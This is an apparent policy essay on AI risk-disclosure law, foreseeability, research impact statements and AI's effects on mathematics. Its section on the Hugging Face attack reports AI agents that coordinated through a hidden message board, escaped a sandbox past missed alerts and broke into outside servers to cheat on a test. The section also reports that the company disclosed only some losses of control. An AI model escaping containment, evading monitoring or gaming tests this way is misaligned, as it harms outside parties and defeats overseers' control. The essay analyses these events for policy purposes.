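Suppose instead that the agent hacks 60 pacemakers, one a week, and kills one person each time. This route is on the list, so whether the risk counts depends on whether the 60 attacks make up a single incident. California's statute does not define "incident". If one agent carried out all the attacks on one instruction, the state could reasonably call them a single incident. That would be much harder to argue if 60 copies of the agent carried them out for 60 different users.

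The pacemaker case also shows a mismatch between the law's two kinds of report. If the company had lost control of the agent, it would have had to report each death as a critical safety incident, because that category requires only one death or injury. But it would not have had to warn anyone beforehand that such deaths were likely.

There are some good reasons to treat a single large event differently. Sixty simultaneous casualties can overwhelm a hospital that could treat the same number over a year. When deaths happen separately, people also have a chance to notice the problem and correct it after the fifth or the tenth. And ordinary lawsuits can deal with a single death more easily than with a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible.

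The point about noticing seems weak for chatbots. Sixty families in sixty towns, each with a different doctor, may never learn that the same model advised all of their relatives. Generally, only the developer can search its records for the pattern. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states are already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI has said that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model. Even if the states proved every allegation, the risk of such deaths would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

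The single-incident rule therefore makes sense for an emergency agency preparing for disasters, but it is harder to justify in a law that is also meant to make developers tell the public what they know.

### A narrow list or a broad one

The argument for a narrow list runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies can obey a reporting duty, and courts can enforce it, only if they can tell which harms it covers.
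2. People can count deaths and repair bills, but they disagree about what manipulation is and about when a model has harmed somebody's rights.
3. Every additional harm takes up testers' and regulators' time, and few people are qualified to do either job.
4. Other laws already deal with discrimination, fraud and defective products.
5. Disclosure laws should therefore cover only very large physical and financial harms.

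The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a company assessing a catastrophic risk cannot count the victims of an attack that has not happened and must guess whether the toll would exceed 50. The fourth is incomplete, because most of those laws provide a remedy after the harm and do not require a developer to share what it knew beforehand. The third seems the strongest. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter shared some of this concern and suggested that the Commission say publicly that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

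Supporters of a broad list can argue this way:

1. Legislatures require disclosure because developers know things that outsiders cannot find out.
2. Developers have private evidence about slow and scattered harms, as well as about possible disasters.
3. Scattered harms can add up to as much suffering as a disaster.
4. A report does not stop a company from releasing a model, so it costs little to include a harm that later proves minor.
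5. Disclosure laws should therefore cover slow and scattered harms too.

The fourth premise depends on companies writing a thoughtful passage about each harm. If they paste in standard warnings, a longer list makes the report harder to use. Causation is also a problem, because a developer may be unable to tell whether its model changed anyone's vote or only repeated what voters already believed.

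American lawmakers also face a constitutional obstacle. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A state that required reports on political manipulation by AI models could expect a similar challenge, but requiring reports on nerve agents raises less of a constitutional problem.

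A legislature can use different lists of harms for different documents. Arnold and Llerena suggest covering a wide range of events when a report is short and easy to produce, and keeping narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. This seems right, since a company could write one paragraph a year about its chatbot's medical errors without much trouble, and the 24-hour deadline could still apply only to emergencies.

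### What makes a harm foreseeable

California's definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's definition of systemic risk both depend on foreseeability, but neither law defines the term. Lawyers will probably borrow from negligence and product safety law, where a harm is foreseeable if the developer knew of it or if a reasonably careful developer in the same position would have anticipated it.

If a company sells a chatbot to pharmacies and its test logs show that the chatbot confuses two drugs with similar names, the company has actual knowledge of the problem. The chatbot might also give wrong doses in Spanish, which the company doesn't know because it never tested the chatbot in Spanish. But a careful developer selling to pharmacies in Texas would have checked. If the law covered only known risks, a company could avoid disclosing a risk by not testing for it.

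The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, teenagers might ask the pharmacy chatbot how much cough medicine they would need to get high. The company didn't intend this use but could easily predict it. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires providers to assess risks from this kind of misuse as well as from intended use.

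The last part of that definition matters more as agents work together. The EU Code likewise tells companies to consider what software others may foreseeably build a model into, and how much computing power a user may give it. A model that seems harmless in a short test may find an attack when it is run for a thousand times as long.

A harm can be foreseeable without being probable. In 1951 a ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and welding work at a wharf set the oil alight. Two lawsuits about the fire reached the Privy Council in London, then Australia's highest court of appeal. In *Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), the judges accepted a finding that nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), they held that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and had no good reason to ignore it when stopping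 the leak would have been easy. The outcome changed because the second case had different evidence about what a competent engineer would have known, not because the fire was any more probable.

For example, suppose ten developers each run a 0.1% chance per year of an accident that would kill 5,000 people. Each can truthfully say that it is very unlikely to have an accident in any one year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them has an accident within ten years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Each developer's expected toll is five deaths a year. A careful developer would anticipate such an accident and want to tell others about the risk.

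A harm can also be probable without being foreseeable. If most users of a new kind of companion chatbot slowly lost the ability to concentrate, and no earlier research had hinted at this, the first developer could not have foreseen the harm. A later developer might be able to foresee it from what happened to those users. As such evidence accumulates, a report that was complete when it was written can become inadequate within months.

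### Colorado's "reasonably foreseeable" duty

Colorado tried to apply this standard to discrimination in its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. The law required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. A system was high-risk if it played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers also had to disclose such risks to the state's attorney general and their business customers within 90 days of discovering that a system in use had caused, or had probably caused, discrimination.

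Suppose an employer buys software that marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and this disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. If the developer had compared the scores of men and women, it would have known of the problem. Even if it had not, a careful developer would have anticipated the problem, because women take such breaks more often than men. But if the employer broke its contract by using the software to decide whom to lay off, the developer's duty would not have extended to the results. Colorado's law therefore covered a narrower range of foreseeable misuse than the EU's does.

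The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies on notices and explanations and drops the general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination. Businesses had complained that they could not tell what that duty required. They could make much the same complaint about the EU's wording, although the Code of Practice sets out steps that a company can follow.

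### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to get an accurate measurement. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Without being told to, the agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into outside systems in search of answers to the test (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

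They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had also accessed five customer datasets. It discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests only on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

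OpenAI had seen several warning signs by then. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal system they were using to communicate. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the system, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

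In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta treats this history as proof of foreseeability. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta adds that the company had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that monitoring was robust and sandboxes were secure while breaking its own internal policies.

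According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and asks for court-ordered changes and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

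OpenAI has responded to the suit in statements to the press. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). In its technical report, the company concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the missed signals could have led to an earlier response.

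OpenAI's reply about other labs may not help it much in arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. If every lab had recognised the problem before July, a careful developer would have anticipated it, though the reply is a stronger defence if the others recognised it only afterwards. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions by their own models in the weeks after the attack, so the public record does not establish when each company knew.

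Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not every step that led to it. Here, that is damage to an outsider by an agent that has escaped its test environment. Nobody could have predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face on 11 July to find the answers to a particular test, and Arnold and Llerena think it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected the agents to escape or to carry out such a sophisticated plan. But people at OpenAI had thought about something close to the general kind of harm for years. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that it was one of the topics they worked on there (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

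OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not understand the significance of what the internal team had seen in May. If the test is whether the company actually knew, it could dispute whether one team's observation counts as the company's knowledge. This argument has less force under the careful-developer standard, because a careful company would make sure that news of an escape reached the people in charge of containment.

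The case for foreseeability therefore looks strong from late June, when staff had received an alert, knew of a route to the internet and had agents built to hack. It was weaker in early May, before anyone had seen an agent get out. "Entirely foreseeable" may prove right, but that depends on internal records the public has not seen.

### Foreseeable, but perhaps not reportable

Even a clearly foreseeable attack might not have triggered a report under SB 53. KQED says the law did not require one, but Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. They think the attack may have met the law's conditions on deception and test design, but doubt that it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Deciding that point would take details that an incident report is supposed to provide, but officials can't demand those details until they know that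 the attack met the condition.

European law may have a different gap. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

California's politicians have been reconsidering their choice. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the attack that the law was strong. But in September he said it had been a mistake not to cover such attacks (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That month Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

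Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, that show advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed the state a report in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Officials would also have received many reports about escapes that caused no harm. The number seems manageable, given a little over 80 losses of control at one company, particularly if companies could send the minor reports in batches.

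### How developers can look for harms

A careful developer needs a method for finding harms it does not yet know about, and the EU Code prescribes one. The company lists possible risks, examines the nature and source of each, and decides which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it then writes scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model, and estimates probability and severity. The Code applies the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete, and directs companies to consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading.

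Lists of known harms are the simplest starting point. They keep a team from forgetting an entire category, such as privacy, just because nobody on the team works on it. But an item like "loss of control" is so general that a team can tick it without asking how it might happen in its own work.

Past incidents are more specific. The Code tells companies to review historical data and incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems that have gone wrong. In spring 2026, an OpenAI team could have learned from outside the company that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found models routinely cheating on its hardest tasks. In April, as KQED recounts, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and it did so and then went further than the researcher had asked. Neither event was quite the same as an unprompted attack on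 another company, but together they gave the team good reason to check how securely its own models were contained. This method's weakness is that it depends on other companies reporting their incidents.

A scenario exercise starts from a particular model and asks what would have to go wrong. A team might work through the following questions before a hacking test:

1. What would the agent do if it could not solve the task?
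2. Which systems can it reach from inside the sandbox, and which of those can reach the internet?
3. If it got out, whose computers might hold something it wanted?
4. What would staff see first, and who would have the authority to stop the test?

OpenAI already knew of 198 tasks, out of 898 in this test, that none of its models had ever solved. Investigators later found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The company now lists the agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of the causes of the attack. A scenario exercise that began with the unsolved tasks might have raised the possibility that such persistence could lead to an attack, though this is much easier to see in hindsight.

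Consulting affected people gives developers knowledge they lack. The Code mentions interviews, surveys and community consultations, including with vulnerable groups. A hospital pharmacist would probably think of mix-ups between drug names sooner than a software engineer, and a blind user would notice that a safety warning appears only as an image. Consultation is less useful for finding hidden abilities. Hugging Face's engineers could have told OpenAI which Hugging Face systems an intruder would target, but not that OpenAI's agents were passing each other notes.

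AI tools can also suggest harms. Zijie Wang, Chinmay Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built *Farsight*, which shows people designing an AI application relevant news reports and a list of possible uses and harms generated by a language model. In a study with 42 such designers, participants became better at identifying harms on their own after using it. These tools are fast, so they are useful for producing a first list. A person still has to decide which suggestions matter, though a developer might be tempted to paste the output straight into its report. A model trained on past writing may also miss a harm that nobody has written about.

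The Code adds open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions. It also requires monitoring after release, through user feedback, bug bounties and similar means. These methods matter because discussion beforehand would never reveal some abilities.

### How often developers write risks down

*RiskRAG* (Pooja Rao, Sanja Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 450,000 model cards from Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had risk text copied from a small set of other cards. That leaves roughly 2,500 cards, fewer than six in a thousand, with original text about risk.

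Some of the copying is reasonable, because many models on the platform are small variations on a popular one and probably share most of its weaknesses. But retraining a general model to answer legal questions creates new ways for it to do harm, and the copied text will not cover them. The platform also hosts many hobby projects, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how the largest companies behave. *What's documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered about 32,000 cards in an earlier count and found a similar pattern. Developers filled in the section on training far more often than those on limitations or evaluation.

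Rao and colleagues then built RiskRAG, a tool that searches the existing model cards and about 600 real incidents for material relevant to a given model. It then drafts a report that ranks the risks, ties them to particular uses and suggests precautions. In a study with 50 developers, participants preferred these reports to standard model cards. A second study, with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, found that the reports encouraged people to choose a model more carefully. Neither study measured whether the reports identified harms that later occurred. Because RiskRAG draws on existing documents, its reports have the same gaps.

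The largest companies write much longer documents, but these also have gaps. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute graded seven leading developers. Only three reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Even the narrowest disclosure laws cover these harms. The index predates the American laws, so it shows what companies chose to report before any state required them to.

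## Reporting harm from research and harm to research

A research paper can lead to harm before anyone has built a product from it. A better method for recognising faces in poor light might help rescuers find a lost hiker, or help police follow a dissident home. AI can also harm research itself, for example if people use it to write more papers than journals can check. "Negative impacts on research and society" can mean either kind of harm, and each needs a different kind of report. Researchers can describe the likely uses of their own face recognition method, but no single researcher can see what is happening across thousands of journals.

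Disclosure laws do not cover most research papers. The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Researchers have therefore written their own rules about harm to society, mostly through the conferences that publish their work.

### How impact statements began

In an impact statement, researchers describe the possible consequences of their work for society. In 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues proposed, in *It's Time to Do Something*, that computer scientists obtain such statements through peer review, the check by other experts that a paper must pass before publication. Reviewers would expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. According to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara,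 Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021), the proposal aimed to make the research community aware of possible harms and to encourage work on reducing them.

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every accepted paper to include a section on its ethical aspects and its future consequences for society, positive and negative. The section did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers could refer a paper to a separate group of ethics experts.

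The organisers gave short and somewhat contradictory instructions. They warned in the call for papers that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, but promised elsewhere not to reject one solely because of its impact statement. They also let researchers whose work was very theoretical write that the section did not apply.

### What the authors wrote

Nanayakkara and colleagues put the conference's 1,899 papers in random order and read the impact statements, stopping after 300 because new ones added little. One researcher sorted passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the sorting. Their counts combine good and bad effects, so a method that saves electricity and one that wastes it both fall under "environment".

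| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6.3% |
| Media, including misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common theme in this table, is mainly a technical merit. Some authors listed such merits without saying how they would affect anyone outside the field.

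The statements also varied widely in how specific they were. One paper on an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers warned that the algorithm might encourage automated calls and texts, which could cost some of those workers their jobs. A health agency could act on that warning, for instance by deciding in advance to keep home visits. A brief caveat in another paper, added after a description of its method's benefits, would be hard for anyone to act on because it said only that the method, like any of its type, might find military uses.

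About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though some named only a field such as health care. About 10% mentioned timing, rarely in more detail than "immediate" or "long-term". In 24% of the statements, the authors suggested who should take precautions, and in another 7.3% they recommended precautions without saying who should take them.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers that remained after the conference took one down. They measured the statements' length and vocabulary and compared them across subjects, regions and types of employer. The average statement had 169 words, or about seven sentences. They judged that 185 papers, about 10%, had in effect opted out. The rate was 25% in theory and 2% in applications, so three-quarters of the theory papers included some discussion even though the organisers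 had given their authors the option not to.

Neither team counted how many authors named a harm. Ashurst and colleagues came closest, finding a synonym of "negative" in 80% of statements and a synonym of "positive" in 90%. They call this a crude proxy. It misses an author who writes that a tool "could help governments track protesters" and includes one who only mentions "negative examples" in the training data, so the true share could be well above or below 80%. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found statements that listed only benefits, and a few whose authors denied that their work could do any harm.

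The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. But in a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, which both teams cite, the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

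### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section in 2021. After surveying authors and consulting other researchers, the organisers concluded that people wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They introduced a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could use for another experiment instead.

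The checklist had one clear advantage, since researchers could no longer answer the question with a list of benefits. But Ashurst and colleagues point out that outsiders may find it harder to follow how researchers deal with harm when the discussion can be anywhere in a paper. They blame the weak statements of 2020 on poor incentives and unclear expectations, and caution that a single year with little guidance cannot show how well impact statements might work.

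Other conferences have different rules. The International Conference on Machine Learning began requiring impact statements in 2024, but gave authors a stock sentence to use if they saw nothing that needed highlighting. The International Conference on Learning Representations made ethics statements optional for its 2026 meeting, but required authors to disclose any use of language models, a rule that concerns how AI might affect research.

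### Making money depend on the statement

Conference rules apply when the work is nearly finished, so an author who notices a serious problem a week before the deadline can do little except mention it. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described in 2021, takes place at the start of a project instead. Researchers applying to a major AI grant programme at the university describe the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The programme releases funds only after the researchers complete the review.

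The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, unrepresentative data, and the possible misuse of useful technology. In a survey of researchers who had gone through the process, 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. The respondents had needed the panel's cooperation to get funding, so they may have answered a little generously. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether the redesigned projects did less harm.

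Even so, Stanford's approach looks more promising than the NeurIPS statements because researchers can still change their plans. But it would take much more time at a large conference. If a panel spent two hours on each case, 41 proposals would take 82 hours, while the 1,898 NeurIPS papers would take 3,796 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A funder could manage that more easily than volunteer reviewers, perhaps by sending only the riskier projects to a panel.

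### Faster research and slower checking

Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 27% thought they had adequate training in using them.

Much of the best evidence on how scientists use AI comes from the companies that sell it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported more insights from other fields.

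Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In the study's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics, so probably few were sceptics.

Scientists in the Google survey also reported drawbacks. Their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to 41%, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which would reduce a saving of seven hours to less than five and a quarter. Hall notes that the survey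 recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent users of AI.

A longer backlog can be harmless, because a laboratory with more good ideas than it can test may choose the best of them, but it becomes a problem if weak ideas crowd out strong ones. Codreanu and colleagues also report a tilt towards safer questions, which seems more worrying. Some critics argue that models trained on existing papers will steer scientists towards familiar topics. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI what to investigate, so if the critics are right, many of them could be getting similar suggestions.

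Scientific American reports that editors of mathematics journals are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the publishing committee of the International Mathematical Union, told the magazine that AI can be very helpful when people use it responsibly, but that the benefit is becoming small next to "the huge mess around it".

Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a month and its referees can check 110. If AI raises submissions to 150, the referees check only ten more papers a month than before, and the queue grows by 40 a month. After a year, 480 papers are waiting, which is more than four months of work. An excellent paper submitted then has to wait behind all of them, whether or not its author used AI to write it.

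Evidence that AI has made papers less reliable is more limited. Codreanu and colleagues list several fears, including invented facts and poor research that looks scientific, but say that these debates have drawn on little data. Proofs are easier to check than most results because mathematicians can test them against formal rules, often by computer. To confirm what a protein does, a biologist has to make it and test it in a living system.

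### Credit and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians have made the most detailed complaint about harm to research. In June 2026 the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a community initiative endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, called for action on the problems AI was causing in the field. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Three days later Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

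Part of the medallists' complaint is about credit. They say that companies often announce solutions in a rush, without a proper write-up or citations of the earlier work the solutions rely on. Hall mentions accusations that AI companies have scooped academics by publishing results the academics were already close to.

Unpublished work is especially hard to protect. Suppose a doctoral student discusses half a proof with a chatbot, and six months later the company that runs it announces the whole proof. The student may suspect that the company used the conversation, but the company could also have reached the proof independently, and only it can check its training data and staff access records. A dated account of the model's training data would help show whether the company used the student's work.

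The medallists' larger worry is the loss of understanding. Their argument depends on four steps, the third of which they leave mostly implicit:

1. Solving a famous problem matters chiefly because the attempt produces new ideas, methods and trained people.
2. A company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the answer without producing much of the rest.
3. People have less reason to work on a problem once somebody has solved it.
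4. Mathematics could therefore solve more problems while its practitioners understand less.

A story from another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, illustrates the first step. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of eleven. He worked out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences, and so on. Starting from 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, this gives 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, and finally 6 and 6. He never found a proof, but he discovered a general rule about such sequences and understood the subject much better when it later came up in class.

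Gowers nevertheless declined to sign. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he thinks the first step describes only some mathematicians. Others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he does not want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. His objection weakens the claim that mathematics has one proper goal, but the harm remains, because people who love solving problems also lose something when a company solves them first.

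Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disputes the second step. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. A "village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what an AI system produces, as they do with difficult human work.

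Nguyen could be right, but only if enough people want to live in that village. The medallists doubt that AI's ideas will be fully realized unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. Outsiders could test this by counting how many AI proofs have a clear human-written explanation a year or two later. The medallists also accept that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study, and they say the outcome will depend largely on who controls the technology.

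Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that many of the mathematicians regard their field as a test case for others. It is probably a good test case for disputes over credit, but it may be a poor guide to medicine, where a drug that works is valuable even if nobody yet understands why, and where testing is a far greater obstacle.

### What a report on harm to research could contain

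None of the disclosure regimes in California, New York, Illinois and the EU specifically requires developers to report effects on research. A large number of bad papers would not meet the American definition of catastrophic risk, because it is not one of the listed ways of causing mass casualties or property damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", so a developer could decide that damage to science qualifies. But harm to research is not among the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess.

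A useful report would need five parts: the affected field, the mechanism of harm, a measurable indicator, the uncertainty and the remedy. Here is how an invented company might fill them in before releasing a model that is good at writing proofs.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Affected field | Number theory, especially its journals and doctoral students |
| Mechanism | Users submit proofs faster than referees can check them |
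| Indicator | Median wait for a first decision at ten named journals, now 20 weeks |
| Uncertainty | The wait may rise to between 22 and 32 weeks, but rival models will contribute and the estimate rests on one earlier release |
| Remedy | The company will publish computer-checkable versions of its own proofs, help users to do the same, pay for extra referees if the wait passes 26 weeks, and report again in a year |

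The company has to name a field because a model that floods mathematics journals may hardly affect archaeology. Outsiders should also be able to collect the indicator, so that they can check the figure. The remedy specifies who will act and when, details that were often missing from impact statements. The remedy would not solve every problem in the field, since a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without helping any student understand it.

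Attributing the harm to one company would be difficult because several models will have contributed to the longer wait. Each developer could report how heavily people in a field use its model and for which tasks, and a regulator or scientific body could combine the figures. Google and OpenAI have already shown that they can analyse scientists' conversations on a large scale without naming anyone, but they choose when to do so and which results to publish. A short yearly report from the largest developers would give scientists figures to compare from year to year.

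### Whether anyone can predict such effects

Some critics think that reports on harm from research, or to it, are bound to be empty. Their case goes something like this:

1. The effects of a discovery or a model depend on what other people later do with it.
2. Researchers and developers have no special skill at predicting that.
3. People who must write about something they cannot predict will write something vague and safe.
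4. Readers will therefore learn little, and may even feel falsely reassured.

In a 2018 essay cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, Eytan Adar worried that computer scientists would write statements closer to "speculative fiction". That worry is partly justified, but a harm can be foreseeable even if nobody can predict exactly when or how it will occur, and researchers can ask for help. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16% of the researchers had sought outside support with their statements.

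Developers have also anticipated at least one effect on research. In *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), published two months before the survey on backlogs, Google DeepMind told policymakers and science funders that the most urgent question was how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. It also called for new approaches to keep peer review working. The company was partly describing a problem that was already becoming visible, but a developer's annual reports can be quite useful even if they only describe what it has observed.

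The third step is the hardest to answer, and many of the NeurIPS statements are evidence of this. Asking for facts would help, because a company can copy "we expect no significant effects on research" from one report to the next, but it has to look up how long authors are waiting at ten particular journals. It might still pick a flattering indicator, so scientific bodies such as the International Mathematical Union should probably choose the indicators for their own fields.

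Conferences could also ask narrower questions. Asking who would be worse off if a method worked perfectly should produce better answers than asking about its effects on society in general. Conferences should also keep letting some authors decline to answer. The shortest statements at NeurIPS in 2020 consisted of the words "Not applicable", and for a purely theoretical result that may be more honest than speculating about a remote application such as self-driving cars.

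## How anyone can tell whether a disclosure is true

A developer can publish a risk report on time and in the right format and still give readers a false picture of its model. Besides being published, a report should be complete, leaving out nothing important that the developer knows. It should also be accurate and come with evidence that an outsider can check.

Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company reports one result, that the model correctly answered 12% of a set of expert-level questions, and concludes that the risk is acceptable.

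| Quality | The company's report |
|---|---|
| Published | Yes, on the company's website on release day |
| Complete | No, it omits a second test, in which novices using the model completed most of a laboratory procedure |
| Accurate | No, an employee copied the 12% from the report on an older model, and the new model scored 31% |
| Open to checking | No, outsiders have neither the questions nor the model's answers |

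A reader could not tell this report from an honest one. If the company published the questions, other researchers could repeat the test on the released model and would probably notice the wrong score, but they still wouldn't learn about the second test. Omissions are generally harder to find than errors, because only people inside the company know how many tests it ran.

### Trusting developers and checking on them

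California's SB 53 follows an approach that its supporters call "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. The idea comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

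The Carnegie report presents disclosure laws as a way out of a dilemma: lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later, but only if the disclosures are true. A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still say California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

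Americans for Responsible Innovation, in a critique of SB 53 as a model for federal law, says the statute provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes the California expert group, which warned that tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence and therefore called for independent verification.

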